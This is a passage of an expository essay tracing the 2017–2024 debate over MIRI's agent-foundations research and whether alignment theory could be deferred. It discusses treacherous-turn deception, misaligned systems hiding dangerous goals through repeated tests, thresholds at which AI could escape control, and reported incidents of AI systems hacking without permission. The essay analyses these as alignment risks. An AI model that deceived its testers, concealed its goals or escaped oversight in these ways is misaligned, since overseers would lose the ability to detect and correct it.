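Dewey did not think any of this was many orders of magnitude harder than what AI systems could already learn. Christiano had argued that a wide range of behaviour would be good enough, so a system would not have to imitate human judgement perfectly. The approach also suited the AI research of the day, so Dewey would have been very surprised if it did not apply to early advanced systems. And it did not require researchers to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before building anything.

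In his 2017 talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey praised a joint project by OpenAI and Google DeepMind on learning from human feedback. An AI system shows a person several behaviours, the person rates them, and the system learns from the ratings. The project was evidence that AI researchers would take up this sort of work. But the person rates the system's behaviour, while Dewey's argument for safety depended on people approving of the reasoning behind it. If a system learns to produce reasoning steps that people like while something else determines what it does, their approval of those steps is very weak evidence that the system is safe.

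In the same talk, Dewey showed an image of a panda altered to make an AI system misclassify it. He used it to illustrate how easily a neural network can do something completely different from what any person would do. Caution could fail in such cases because a system can check in with people only if it detects that something is wrong, and networks of this kind might not.

Dewey also answered the commenter who worried that such systems would never get past human limits. He hoped people would sometimes approve of letting an AI system act on what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. This would require that the system predict their wishes with high confidence, that different people's wishes converge, and that the decision not carry a very high risk of committing humanity to a poor future. He mainly wanted human values to keep steering the world as AI became more powerful, and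 he thought this was also the best route to a very good outcome.

### Would failures come early enough?

Even if he was wrong and the lack of a theory like HRAD does expose people to many important unforeseen problems, Dewey expected some of those problems to show up as failures in earlier, weaker systems, or as difficulties in aligning them. Researchers actively thinking about alignment would then notice and see that they needed a better theory. He thought this more likely than all such failures appearing only once AI systems were powerful enough to have an extremely large impact.

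Dewey was "fairly sure" that there would be exceptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when a system behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong. Failures like this appear only in systems with a wide range of abilities and very powerful reasoning, so weaker systems provide no examples of them. Dewey also noted that the early failures might not help because they might be too rare, come too late, or have no clear connection to HRAD.

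Dewey's prediction could come true even if most of the serious failures stayed hidden in weak systems. Suppose missing theory causes ten kinds of serious failure, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of appearing in a weak system. The chance that at least one appears early, as Dewey predicts, is about 97 per cent. But on average seven would stay hidden, and one of those might be enough for a catastrophe.

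Early failures protect people only if fixing the visible ones also fixes the hidden ones. That could well happen if a single gap in the theory causes many different failures, which is roughly what MIRI believed when it said its research would help with many of them at once. MIRI's view therefore gives Dewey's argument some support. But researchers might not have time to develop a theory after a failure shows they need one. Soares had warned that developers would find it very hard to put the necessary understanding together late in a project. In 2017 Dewey's prediction was a judgement about likelihood, though AI systems have since failed in enough ways to test part of it.

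Dewey was less sure what researchers would do if they were not already thinking about alignment. He therefore thought that getting more researchers to think about it was one of the most valuable things anyone could do at the time. It would make people more likely to respond properly to a warning, whichever theory the warning pointed to.

### His doubts about the 75 per cent

Dewey gave three reasons for not going higher than 75 percent. First, an aligned system much more powerful than a human might be significantly harder to build if its rules of reasoning were learned rather than formally specified, and very little research existed on this. Second, parts of HRAD might turn out to be necessary for reliability. Third, his arguments were loose, and there might be problems he hadn't thought of.

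Dewey's second doubt matters most for deferral. He considered whether learning from humans might be unreliable unless researchers first solved some HRAD problems, such as logical uncertainty and "benign universal priors", the problem of making a method of prediction safe when other intelligent agents may be simulating the system to influence what it predicts. If so, learning from humans is not really an alternative to HRAD, because researchers would have to do part of HRAD first. Dewey thought this looked unlikely.

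The machine-learning researcher in the thread questioned the comparison for a different reason, arguing that HRAD was more about defining problems than solving them. The usual framework for training an agent by reward had gaps, the researcher said, and MIRI had done the best job of finding the problems these could cause. Learning to reason from humans is a proposed solution, so it and HRAD serve different purposes. The researcher expected HRAD to produce mostly negative results, like the finding that AIXI's behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice of starting probabilities. The researcher thought basic insights were probably not the key to building a safe AI system, but might be crucial for being highly confident that a system was safe.

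That useful distinction makes 10 per cent look a little low if "significantly help" includes warning people about a mistake. It supports MIRI's claim that the theory had to come first less strongly, since researchers can learn that a framework is faulty long before they have a complete replacement.

Dai complained that Christiano's plan looked promising partly because so few people had criticised it. That complaint also applies to the 75 per cent figure, as does a remark by another commenter, who was mostly sympathetic to Christiano. The commenter said that because Christiano's approach resembled ordinary machine-learning research, it was more likely to fail for reasons that most of the field would overlook. If so, the popularity of such research is weaker evidence in its favour than Dewey assumed.

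### Why 10 per cent was enough for a grant

Dewey said that the 10 per cent didn't settle how much support HRAD should get. He added three considerations that pointed in different directions.

The first was the effect on the field. Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. HRAD did much less for this than other research, because so few AI researchers were interested in it. In the 2017 talk he said that Open Philanthropy could at least measure whether a field was growing, while it could not run repeated experiments on the long-term future. It had made large grants to Russell and to Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, partly to bring in their students. He also said that a major criterion for Open Philanthropy's work was whether it would be useful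 if AI with roughly human abilities arrived within about 20 years. HRAD did badly on this criterion, because the advisers had thought it especially unlikely to help if powerful AI came soon and through deep learning.

One argument for funding HRAD was that hardly anyone else was likely to pay for it, so Open Philanthropy's money would make a real difference if the research turned out to matter. MIRI could also expand as soon as it had more money, while most other grants for technical safety research took up a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time.

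Together, these considerations made Dewey much keener on other technical research than on HRAD, but still "excited to support at least some HRAD work". He wanted enough of it to keep producing evidence about whether the theory would apply, to give other AI researchers a chance to come across it and become advocates, and to make it reasonably likely that people would find out if he had underrated it. MIRI's existing size seemed about right to him for that, and as far as he knew, its staff did not think they were too few to make steady progress. He was ambivalent about funding MIRI's growth.

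Two commenters thought his reasoning supported a larger sum. Eli suspected that Dewey would have found MIRI's size about right whatever it was, and suggested he imagine it at half or double that size. Even at 10 percent credence, Eli thought as many people should work on HRAD "as are available". The machine-learning researcher argued that Open Philanthropy should fund every decent opportunity, because Good Ventures had a great deal of money and AI safety had few good places to spend it.

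Dewey's numbers can't settle whether MIRI should get more money, because they assume that HRAD is already mature. Extra money would only improve the chance that it matures. If doubling MIRI's budget raised that chance from 10 to 15 per cent, to use invented figures, Dewey's 10 per cent credence would reduce the gain to half a percentage point. That might be worth the money when the danger is a global catastrophe, or a poor use of it if the same researchers could do more elsewhere. Dewey estimated neither how much extra money would improve HRAD's chances nor how much the researchers could do elsewhere, so his preference for keeping MIRI at its existing size did not follow from the 10 per cent.

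## Which underlying beliefs divided the two sides?

Dewey judged HRAD by whether engineers could apply a complete description of reasoning to a real AI system, but many of its supporters wanted something less exact. Issa Rice, in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), reviewed the public arguments, including Dewey's post, and found it unclear what people were disagreeing about.

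Rice wrote the post to explain the strong position that HRAD is the overwhelming priority in alignment research and that people are in serious trouble if they neglect it. The post describes three reasons for believing this, each with its own objections. Rice and David Manheim later turned it into a paper, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022), which added a fourth, more modest argument that the post had set aside.

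### Four cases for HRAD

The modest case for HRAD, called "incidental utility", is that it teaches people something relevant to AI safety, whether or not other research would teach them more. For example, Dai has argued that work on decision theory helps people understand how flawed decision-making could cause an AI system to fail. Someone who accepts this case can still defer most of the theory. The case is easy to defend, though not beyond dispute, since HRAD could do harm overall if it helped people build powerful AI sooner. Dai gave this as a reason for having stopped his own research on decision theory.

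"Deconfusion" is MIRI's word for research that lets people think about a subject without running into contradictions. MIRI claims that people have no hope of aligning advanced AI while they are this confused about agents, counterfactuals and logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky compared the attempt to building a Moon rocket before anyone had invented calculus. On this view, some understanding has to come first, but it need not be a finished theory or even a mathematical one.

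The "precise specification" case requires much more of researchers, who would develop a theory exact enough for people to build an agent from the ground up and have a good idea of how it reasons. If this is the only way to get an aligned system, the theory has to come before capable AI, because engineers can't build the system without it. Abram Demski of MIRI expects that people will eventually be able to build such agents, though this is not necessarily the goal of his own work.

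"Prediction" is more ambitious still. It calls for a theory that could take any agent, including a neural network that nobody understands, and predict roughly what it would do. Rice and Manheim distinguish the two by how many advanced AI systems people must be able to understand and predict. Precise specification requires at least one, while prediction requires all of them.

Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who made the prediction case, but John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, was working towards such a theory. He compared it to statistical mechanics, which explains how things like gases behave from the average behaviour of their particles. Statistical mechanics adds no new laws to quantum mechanics, but without it people could predict very little of interest.

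Rice and Manheim treat deconfusion, precise specification and prediction as claims that alignment is impossible without the research. But the timing differs for prediction, because a theory that predicts arbitrary agents would work on systems that people had already trained. Researchers could finish it after capable AI existed, as long as they had it before they trusted a system with anything dangerous. The deferral would be short and would depend on developers being willing to wait.

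MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion. Dewey's strongest objections were to exact theories, and Rice and Manheim list him among critics who seem to have attributed the prediction case to MIRI. The two sides were therefore partly debating different claims in 2017. Dewey wanted to know whether anyone could apply a complete set of axioms to a neural network, while Soares expected a general improvement in understanding. Dewey had good reason for his reading of HRAD, because the agenda had described a complete theory. But if MIRI mainly wanted deconfusion, its claim that the work can't be deferred becomes harder to assess, because people can become much less confused without knowing whether they understand enough to proceed.

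Rice and Manheim also combine the cases into a logical formula, in which HRAD deserves priority only if AI safety matters, efforts to make machine learning safe are unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the three strong cases is right. Someone confident in Christiano's approach can therefore agree that an exact theory of reasoning exists and still see no need to find it first.

### How far can a rough theory reach?

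Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who criticised HRAD in these discussions, thought a rough theory would not be enough. He pointed out that HRAD has to pass through several stages before it affects anything. People must first learn something about machine learning from the theory, and machine learning must then produce AGI. Rice called a theory "precise" if it stays useful across two or more stages, as theories in physics often do, and "imprecise" if it is useful for one at most.

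Shah expected MIRI's theories to remain imprecise. He made an exception for ideas directly about advanced AI. For example, he thought it important that researchers had corrected the belief that people could always just unplug a dangerous system. But he had the impression that most HRAD research was not of this kind.

Probability theory has survived many stages, from mathematics through statistics to everyday software. Shah's objection therefore depends on theories of reasoning being less exact than probability theory, which people had been arguing about since before Rice's post.

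### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki. Ngo, who joined the AI company DeepMind that year, was trying to explain why he was sceptical of agent foundations.

Ngo began with two useful scientific concepts, momentum and evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with an equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on the whole body, all the genes and the environment. Ngo thought this was because fitness itself is complicated, not only because biologists don't know enough about it.

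A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, thinks intelligence resembles momentum, and so finds it natural to believe that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general, that there is an ideal decision theory, and that AGI will very likely be an agent. Ngo didn't claim that all of these beliefs were false, but he doubted them, mainly because intelligence is messy in people, animals and neural networks, the only places anyone has seen it.

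Ngo considered the counterargument that people can reason about subjects evolution never prepared them for, which might suggest they use some general principle. He replied that an animal can also be fit in an environment it has never encountered, and this doesn't make fitness any easier to formalise.

By 2020 he preferred to frame the disagreement as being about how much people can learn about the AI systems they worry about by studying an agent of unlimited intelligence. A theory of perfect chess, for instance, would let people find the best move in every position but predict very little about how a beginner will lose. This point is close to Dewey's doubt about AIXI, which someone can share while accepting that an ideal theory exists.

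### How MIRI's researchers answered

Demski rejected the idea that his work depended on realism. He didn't think there was a true rationality, a true decision theory or even a true notion of intelligence "out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused after giving up those ideas, and AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while people were so confused about the things that words like "agency" describe. When he returned to the essay later, he agreed that something like rationality realism existed but thought Ngo had described it badly. Becoming a thorough anti-realist would not have changed his view of MIRI's research very much.

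Rob Bensinger gave a similar reason for studying decision theory. He saw problems such as counterfactuals and coordination as gaps in people's best understanding of good reasoning. He did not claim that filling these gaps would produce an equation for intelligence.

Shah took Demski to mean that rationality, like evolutionary fitness, will never yield precise predictions about real systems but is still useful to understand qualitatively. Shah doubted that a qualitative understanding was enough. Physics helps people build large and complicated things, and satellite navigation would not work without relativity. He struggled to think of any way that insights about fitness affected an ordinary person's life, apart from arguments about religion. Discoveries about DNA had many uses, but he regarded DNA as more "real" than fitness.

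Shah was too hard on evolutionary theory. It predicts that bacteria will tend to become resistant to heavily used antibiotics, and that has changed how doctors prescribe them. The prediction is too rough for designing a bacterium, but it helps people anticipate a danger they might otherwise discover too late. A rough theory of agents could be valuable in the same way. Such a theory would support MIRI's case for deconfusion, though Shah would still be right that people could not build an aligned agent from it.

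Belief in a simple theory of intelligence also bears less directly on deferral than Ngo's essay might suggest. If intelligence is like momentum, people are more likely to find the theory early, but so are the AI systems that might take over the work. If intelligence is like fitness, a complete HRAD may be impossible, but that doesn't make it safe to go without one.

In a later comment under the essay, Ngo wrote that his position had changed "dramatically" and that he now endorsed something very close to rationality realism. He wanted researchers to treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. *Richard Ngo's shortform* describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", meaning that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment, and vice versa. When someone asked why he had changed his mind, he could offer only the closest thing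 he had written to an explanation. His view changed while neural networks, which he had used as an example of messy intelligence, became far more capable.

### How many attempts will people get?

People who agree completely about the nature of intelligence can still disagree about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to an enormous one. Takeoff speed mattered in the thread under Dewey's post because a sudden jump would leave people with only one attempt to get it right.

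*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* traces Christiano and Yudkowsky's dispute about takeoff speed roughly to Christiano's 2018 post "Takeoff speeds", in which he explained why he found many of the main arguments for a sudden takeoff unconvincing. The word "slow" can mislead people about his view. In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, he writes that most people in the AI safety community agree growth will eventually be explosively fast, but disagree about how large an effect AI will have before then. He suggests measuring that effect by AI's economic impact before it can double the world's output every year. On the slow view, general AI systems will be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by then.

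Those years would give people many systems to learn from, which helps both with waiting for early failures and with inheritance. But more attempts help only if people can tell when one has gone wrong, and a deceptive system may hide it. Suppose developers test 20 systems that all hide the same dangerous goal. All 20 pass, and the developers know no more about that goal than they did after the first test. Deception can therefore hide a failure even when there is no sudden jump and people have plenty of time to correct the failures they see.

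Timelines, meaning how many years remain until capable AI arrives, are separate from how suddenly it arrives. AI could arrive within five years by gradual steps, or after 50 years in one jump. Short timelines make it less likely that people will finish HRAD in time. Dewey thought they also made HRAD less likely to apply, because AI that arrived soon would more likely resemble the machine learning of 2017. But a shortage of time doesn't make HRAD less necessary. If safe AI requires it, short timelines are a reason to slow AI development.

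Beliefs about timelines and takeoff speed interact. Suppose the theory needs 600 years of one researcher's work, so that 20 people would finish it in 30 years. If capable AI is 15 years away, they will get halfway. But if aligned AI systems as good as those researchers appear a year before dangerous AI does, 1,000 copies could do the remaining 300 years of work in less than four months, provided the work divides neatly among them. If capabilities jump suddenly, the AI systems won't have that year. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for having humans do HRAD, but deferring it to AI systems depends on a gradual takeoff.

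People can also affect how soon AI advances. In the discussion of Ngo's 2026 retrospective, a commenter argued that language models would have come eventually, and that building them sooner had left researchers less "serial research time", meaning time for thinking that has to be done in sequence. Such thinking is hard to speed up by adding people or copies.

### Ngo's defence of agent foundations in 2026

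By August 2026, Ngo was defending the field he had once doubted. In *What just happened*, he argues that alignment researchers planned to advance alignment faster than AI's capabilities and mostly did the opposite. He partly blames them for the scaling up of language models and for the rivalry between the leading AI companies.

Ngo's case for agent foundations follows from this. He thinks practical improvements to existing systems will affect the world mostly in ways researchers can't predict. Deep scientific theories, by contrast, have often applied far beyond the cases that suggested them. He considers agent foundations the only part of alignment research that consistently aims for such theories, so it is the only part he would promote without qualification. He thinks some work on understanding the inside of neural networks could also lead to a scientific revolution, but that its effects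 depend heavily on the judgement of the people involved.

In 2016, MIRI claimed that nobody could safely build capable AI without more theory, whereas Ngo's main complaint is that the alternatives have backfired. One commenter thought practical engineering was fine if takeoff was slow, since people could fix problems as they went. Ngo answered that he would object to practical engineering much less if it hadn't accelerated capabilities so much.

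Several readers asked why theory would not have the same effect. One suggested that expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, had arguably given AI researchers the concept of reward and so sped up the training of AI systems. Ngo said he had some intuitions about why agent foundations helps alignment more than capabilities, but he admitted that his argument had a deep gap he still had to bridge, which leaves his case for theory weaker than his case against practical research.

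Ngo also opposes building automated alignment researchers, the most direct attempt to make inheritance work. In a passage quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he lists this work among the field's continuing mistakes because he considers it very similar to research on making AI more capable.

Another commenter thought events had vindicated Christiano's outlook better than anyone else's. Ngo agreed that people had come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, as Christiano had thought they might. But Ngo separated this prediction from the research strategy that went with it, and he found it bizarre to call technical safety work surprisingly good after so many incidents of AI systems hacking without permission. He was right to separate the two, because MIRI had also expected people to build capable AI without the theory and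 was worried for that reason.

Commenters also returned to whether theory normally comes before engineering. One said that many sciences could develop only after engineers had built something to study, and that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine relied on the research of his friend Joseph Black, who had discovered heat capacity and latent heat, but agreed that the science had also depended heavily on engineering progress. The example fits deconfusion better than it fits a complete theory, because Watt needed some of the concepts before he could build his engine, while the rest of the science came later.

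### Would more money for MIRI have been safer?

Dai, who wrote the most upvoted comment on the retrospective, thought Ngo had given too little weight to how bad people are at strategy and philosophy, including people at MIRI. Ngo had criticised Karnofsky's judgement about AGI without mentioning that MIRI had planned, for a comparable number of years, to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Dai wrote that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been paying for an attempt to build such an AI.

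Dai had long doubted MIRI's plan for a team to build Friendly AI (FAI). In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013), he looked at past attempts to solve philosophical problems and concluded that the team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to all the problems it would need to solve.

Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated the plan in about 2013 and that he could find no clear retraction until much later. He also recalled Jessica Taylor telling him, after 2016, that MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited kind of AI, meant for one decisive task, but he didn't think this affected his point much.

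Ngo replied that the plan would at least have failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations, and if MIRI had never managed that, it would not have gone on to build anything. This answer holds only if MIRI would have refused to go ahead without the theory, and the recruiting that Dai described gives some reason to doubt that. But Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more money from 2017 onwards, and MIRI built no such AI. Dai's wider point holds either way. Finishing HRAD would not have told MIRI what goals to give a powerful system, and a small group that solved the technical problem could still have made a philosophical mistake on everyone's behalf.

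The mathematician who had worked on the field early, and saw little connection between it and current AI, disagreed most sharply with Ngo about the field itself. The mathematician disliked overselling the work and let others decide whether it deserved money or prestige. This is roughly the incidental utility case, except that the mathematician claimed even less usefulness for the work.

The beliefs in this debate support different forms of deferral:

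| Belief | Form of deferral it supports |
|---|---|
| Intelligence has no simple theory | Doing without HRAD, but only if other methods can make AI safe |
| A rough understanding of agents is enough | Leaving the exact theory until later, but not the basic concepts |
| AI will improve gradually and its failures will be visible | Waiting for early failures to show which problems matter |
| Aligned AI will be able to do original research before dangerous AI arrives | Inheritance |
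| Capable AI will arrive before people can finish HRAD | Inheritance, if people can align the first systems without HRAD |
| AI will improve in one sudden jump | None |
| Misaligned AI can hide its failures | None, and it weakens the case for both waiting and inheritance |

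## How did MIRI and Christiano change their positions after 2017?

At the end of 2017, with Open Philanthropy's larger grant in hand, MIRI described how it thought the arrival of AGI could go well. In its post for that year's fundraiser, MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good outcome and asked at each stage what was most likely to have produced it. Its list has eight steps. In the order in which they would happen, they come to roughly this:

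1. Researchers steer the field towards kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align.
2. A careful project with a technical lead builds an AGI, and its developers understand how the system works while they are building it.
3. They give it only the abilities it needs for a small set of science and engineering tasks.
4. The project uses it to develop a technology that ends the period in which AI could suddenly destroy the world.
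5. People then have time to work out what they want in the long run, and to solve the alignment problem for fully autonomous systems.

In this picture, people already defer a lot. The first AGI would not need to know what humanity ultimately values, and people could leave the hardest version of alignment until the danger had passed.

MIRI did not want to defer understanding the first system. It thought developers would have to explain what all of the system's AGI-level computation was for, check every basic assumption behind their case for its safety, and make only changes they could still explain afterwards. It expected that most kinds of AGI could not be aligned after they were built "without long, multi-year delays". It therefore thought the first step had to come before AGI, and aimed its own research at that step.

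At least two readers thought the list was MIRI's plan to build an AGI itself. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explained that MIRI was trying to help future developers choose better designs, not to develop AGI. This is relevant to Dai's complaint that more money for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for an attempt to build a Friendly AI, but it is evidence of what MIRI intended after the fundraiser, not in 2016.

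### Deconfusion and private research

By 2018 MIRI called the goal of its theory "deconfusion", which Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were also confused about infinity. By 20 he was no longer confused, because he had learned better concepts from later mathematicians, although he was no better at mathematics than those of 1700.

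Soares thought people were still confused in this way about AI. Nobody worries that AlphaGo will take over the world, partly because it reasons only about a Go board. Some alignment problems seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but he couldn't say exactly what that means. A hunter-gatherer who thinks the forest is full of spirits is wrong about the real world but is still reasoning about it, unlike a chess program.

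In its 2014 agenda, MIRI had hoped to describe an ideal agent that engineers could use as a standard. Soares now wrote that solving the agenda's problems would not directly tell anyone how to build an aligned AGI. Machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and he said they weren't supposed to. Its value was that it gave people at least one theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, when a few years earlier they had none.

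This answers Dewey's complaint that engineers had never used such a theory to fix a real system, but it also makes progress harder to judge. Soares accepted that, for the time being, people would have to judge progress mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them.

Soares still held that understanding has to come first, though he thought people could reach AGI without it, by trial and error, much as evolution produced human brains. Evolution selected for having descendants, and the people it produced invented birth control. Gradient descent might similarly produce a system whose goals differ from the ones its developers trained it for. Soares believed that even great progress in making existing systems more robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align in practice. But he thought it "very possible" that MIRI could resolve enough of the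 confusion in time.

MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced "Embedded Agency", in which Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski restated the older agenda. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. It has no sharp boundary with its environment, is too small to contain a complete model of that environment, and has to reason about itself. Garrabrant and Demski grouped the problems under decision theory, world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Robust delegation includes the problem of trusting a successor. Subsystem alignment concerns parts of an agent that pursue goals of their own. Taylor had described this danger in 2017 when she explained MIRI's fear of reasoning that designers do not understand. Including subsystem alignment brought the theory a little closer to the problems of trained networks.

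In MIRI's newest research, Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein took a different direction and sought an alternative to gradient descent that would be transparent and easy to align from the start. It could be slower and less efficient than ordinary machine learning, but it had to work on as wide a range of tasks. Soares described this as attacking the same confusions with software experiments, and said that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

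Soares gave no technical details, because MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One worry was that a good theory of alignment might also speed up AI, and he gave two examples to show why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic tracks an upper and a lower bound on each number, so that a programmer knows how large the rounding error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares didn't know whether MIRI's ideas would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

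He also said that researchers thought more freely in private, because they tended to avoid potentially dangerous ideas in public. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, get scientific feedback and raise money.

The policy also made the argument over deferral harder to settle. MIRI was claiming that a certain understanding had to exist before AGI, and outsiders could no longer see how much of it existed. For example, Soares mentioned that he had "stumbled across" a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, in which Löb's theorem makes it difficult for an agent to trust its successor. He said a paper would appear soon, or at least eventually, and MIRI listed it as forthcoming in another post about its 2018 work. Because outsiders couldn't read the solution, it did little to settle whether humans could finish the theory.

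### What failed in 2020

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had made limited progress. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. The work stopped partly because it was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

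People can easily misread this as an admission that HRAD had failed. Soares was talking about the attempt to find new foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent. MIRI continued its work on agent foundations alongside it, and that year it was most interested in two results:

- Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as something that depends on how one divides up the situation, while the usual model takes a fixed boundary for granted.
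- *Infra-Bayesianism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. A small agent in a large world is nearly always in this position.

The failure still matters for MIRI's case because, on the 2017 view, somebody had to find a kind of AGI that was easier to align, and this had been MIRI's most direct attempt to find one.

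Views within MIRI also varied. MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger spent much of 2020 comparing 11 proposals for making advanced machine-learning systems safe. In another piece, he argued that a form of Christiano's amplification would train a system towards the right objective. Soares had praised Christiano in 2018 as a top-tier researcher who was tackling the core problems directly. But MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most outside proposals, and said that losing confidence in their own work had not made them more confident in the alternatives. They had given up on one way of gaining the understanding they wanted, but still thought people needed that understanding.

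### Why Yudkowsky did not want AI to solve alignment

In a November 2021 discussion that MIRI later published, Yudkowsky answered a proposal from Ngo that resembles inheritance. Ngo had suggested that people might build AI systems that were good at alignment research but not at making and carrying out long-term plans in the world. Shah summarized this as narrow AI that could save the world but not destroy it. Ngo did not endorse that summary, because he thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems in ways that could destroy the world.

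Yudkowsky rejected the proposal itself, arguing that an AI system good enough to make the difference would be dangerous because its work was so powerful, whatever method it used. He compared asking for a system weak enough to be safe that still does world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water". Shah reminded him that he had earlier called the idea one of the more plausible miracles anyone had specified in advance.

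Yudkowsky also thought other people were more hopeful because they never described a single AI that had to be both powerful and safe. In his account, they imagine an AI that designs molecular machinery when asked how powerful it will be, but one that gives a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it will be. He thought a concrete description would expose the problem, because no human could check the enormous number of instructions that the molecular machinery would need.

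This is a good test for any proposal for inheritance. But much of the work that HRAD left unfinished differs from Yudkowsky's example of molecular machinery, because people can check a theorem without releasing anything into the world. Checking whether the theorem's definitions capture what matters for safety is much harder, and his objection is strongest there.

Ngo answered that not every general intelligence can destroy the world, since humans can't do it by themselves. Shah expected AI systems to move gradually from simple rules of thumb to deeper planning, which might leave a period when they could help without being able to take over. He wished the discussion had spent more time on whether limited AI could do alignment research, which he considered a major crux.

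If a system could do useful alignment research at 60 on a single scale of ability but could escape control only at 80, developers would have a range in which to use it. If the two thresholds were reversed, they would have no such range. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure either threshold.

The 2014 agenda said that early smarter-than-human systems could do some of the research if people could trust the results. Yudkowsky was much less open to this possibility in 2021, but he was not one of the agenda's two authors, so the difference doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

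Eliezer Yudkowsky published his best-known statement of these views, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", in June 2022. He argued that people would have to succeed on their first attempt at aligning a system capable of killing everyone, and that no output of an AGI would be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for humans to check beforehand. He also acknowledged that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent description of an agent that would let people shut it down.

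Yet he did not think alignment was impossible in principle. He wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from 100 years in the future containing the simple ideas that really work. This fits what he had told Open Philanthropy in 2016 about good ideas looking obvious afterwards. In his view, people lacked the necessary understanding, and by 2022 he didn't expect them to gain it in time.

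### From research to a halt

MIRI acted on this pessimism in its next strategy. In a 2024 post, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that MIRI's first objective was an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, had "drastically changed". Public communication would support the policy work, and research would probably come third.

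Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. First, MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because some of its staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. Second, politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of MIRI's researchers, in which most took part, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

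MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described a halt to AI development long enough "for the world to find some realistic path forward". So MIRI still held that understanding must come first, but now as a condition for ending the halt. It had concluded that people couldn't speed up the theory enough and had to slow down AI instead.

According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 post, Soares and Yudkowsky now thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and then let the smarter people work out alignment.

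Like Christiano's plan, this is a form of deferral in which today's researchers leave the theory to someone more capable. Christiano wanted to leave it to aligned AI systems, and Soares and Yudkowsky to people, whose motives would be human from the start. That is an advantage, although a commenter under a later newsletter worried that people bred for intelligence might come to despise everyone else.

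The disadvantage of this plan is that it would take a long time. One commenter on the 2024 post thought copying minds was many decades away and extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years away. Another thought work on enhancement should begin immediately, in case a pause did not last. The plan depends on a long halt, while Christiano's could in principle work as AI advances.

In a comment attached to the post, Lisa Thiergart, another MIRI staff member, disagreed with the new priorities. She argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and she wanted more technical work that could support regulation, including theoretical frameworks that drew on MIRI's experience with agent foundations.

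In its next round of updates, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. AI had advanced quickly, and Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough. Before deciding to part with the team, MIRI's leadership had considered giving it a new focus or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (posting as abramdemski, 2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been without a job for a little over a month.

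A reader of the announcement asked why MIRI would stop supporting researchers who were trying to solve the problem if the purpose of a pause was to allow time to solve it. Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. He thought it was good, on balance, that the field existed. His reply leaves it unclear whether the leaders doubted the direction of the work as well as its speed. The announcement mentions only speed.

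Another commenter at first thought that dropping the team was a very bad decision, because if AI systems became able to help with this kind of research, people would want human work ready for them to build on. After talking to the team, the commenter decided that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work.

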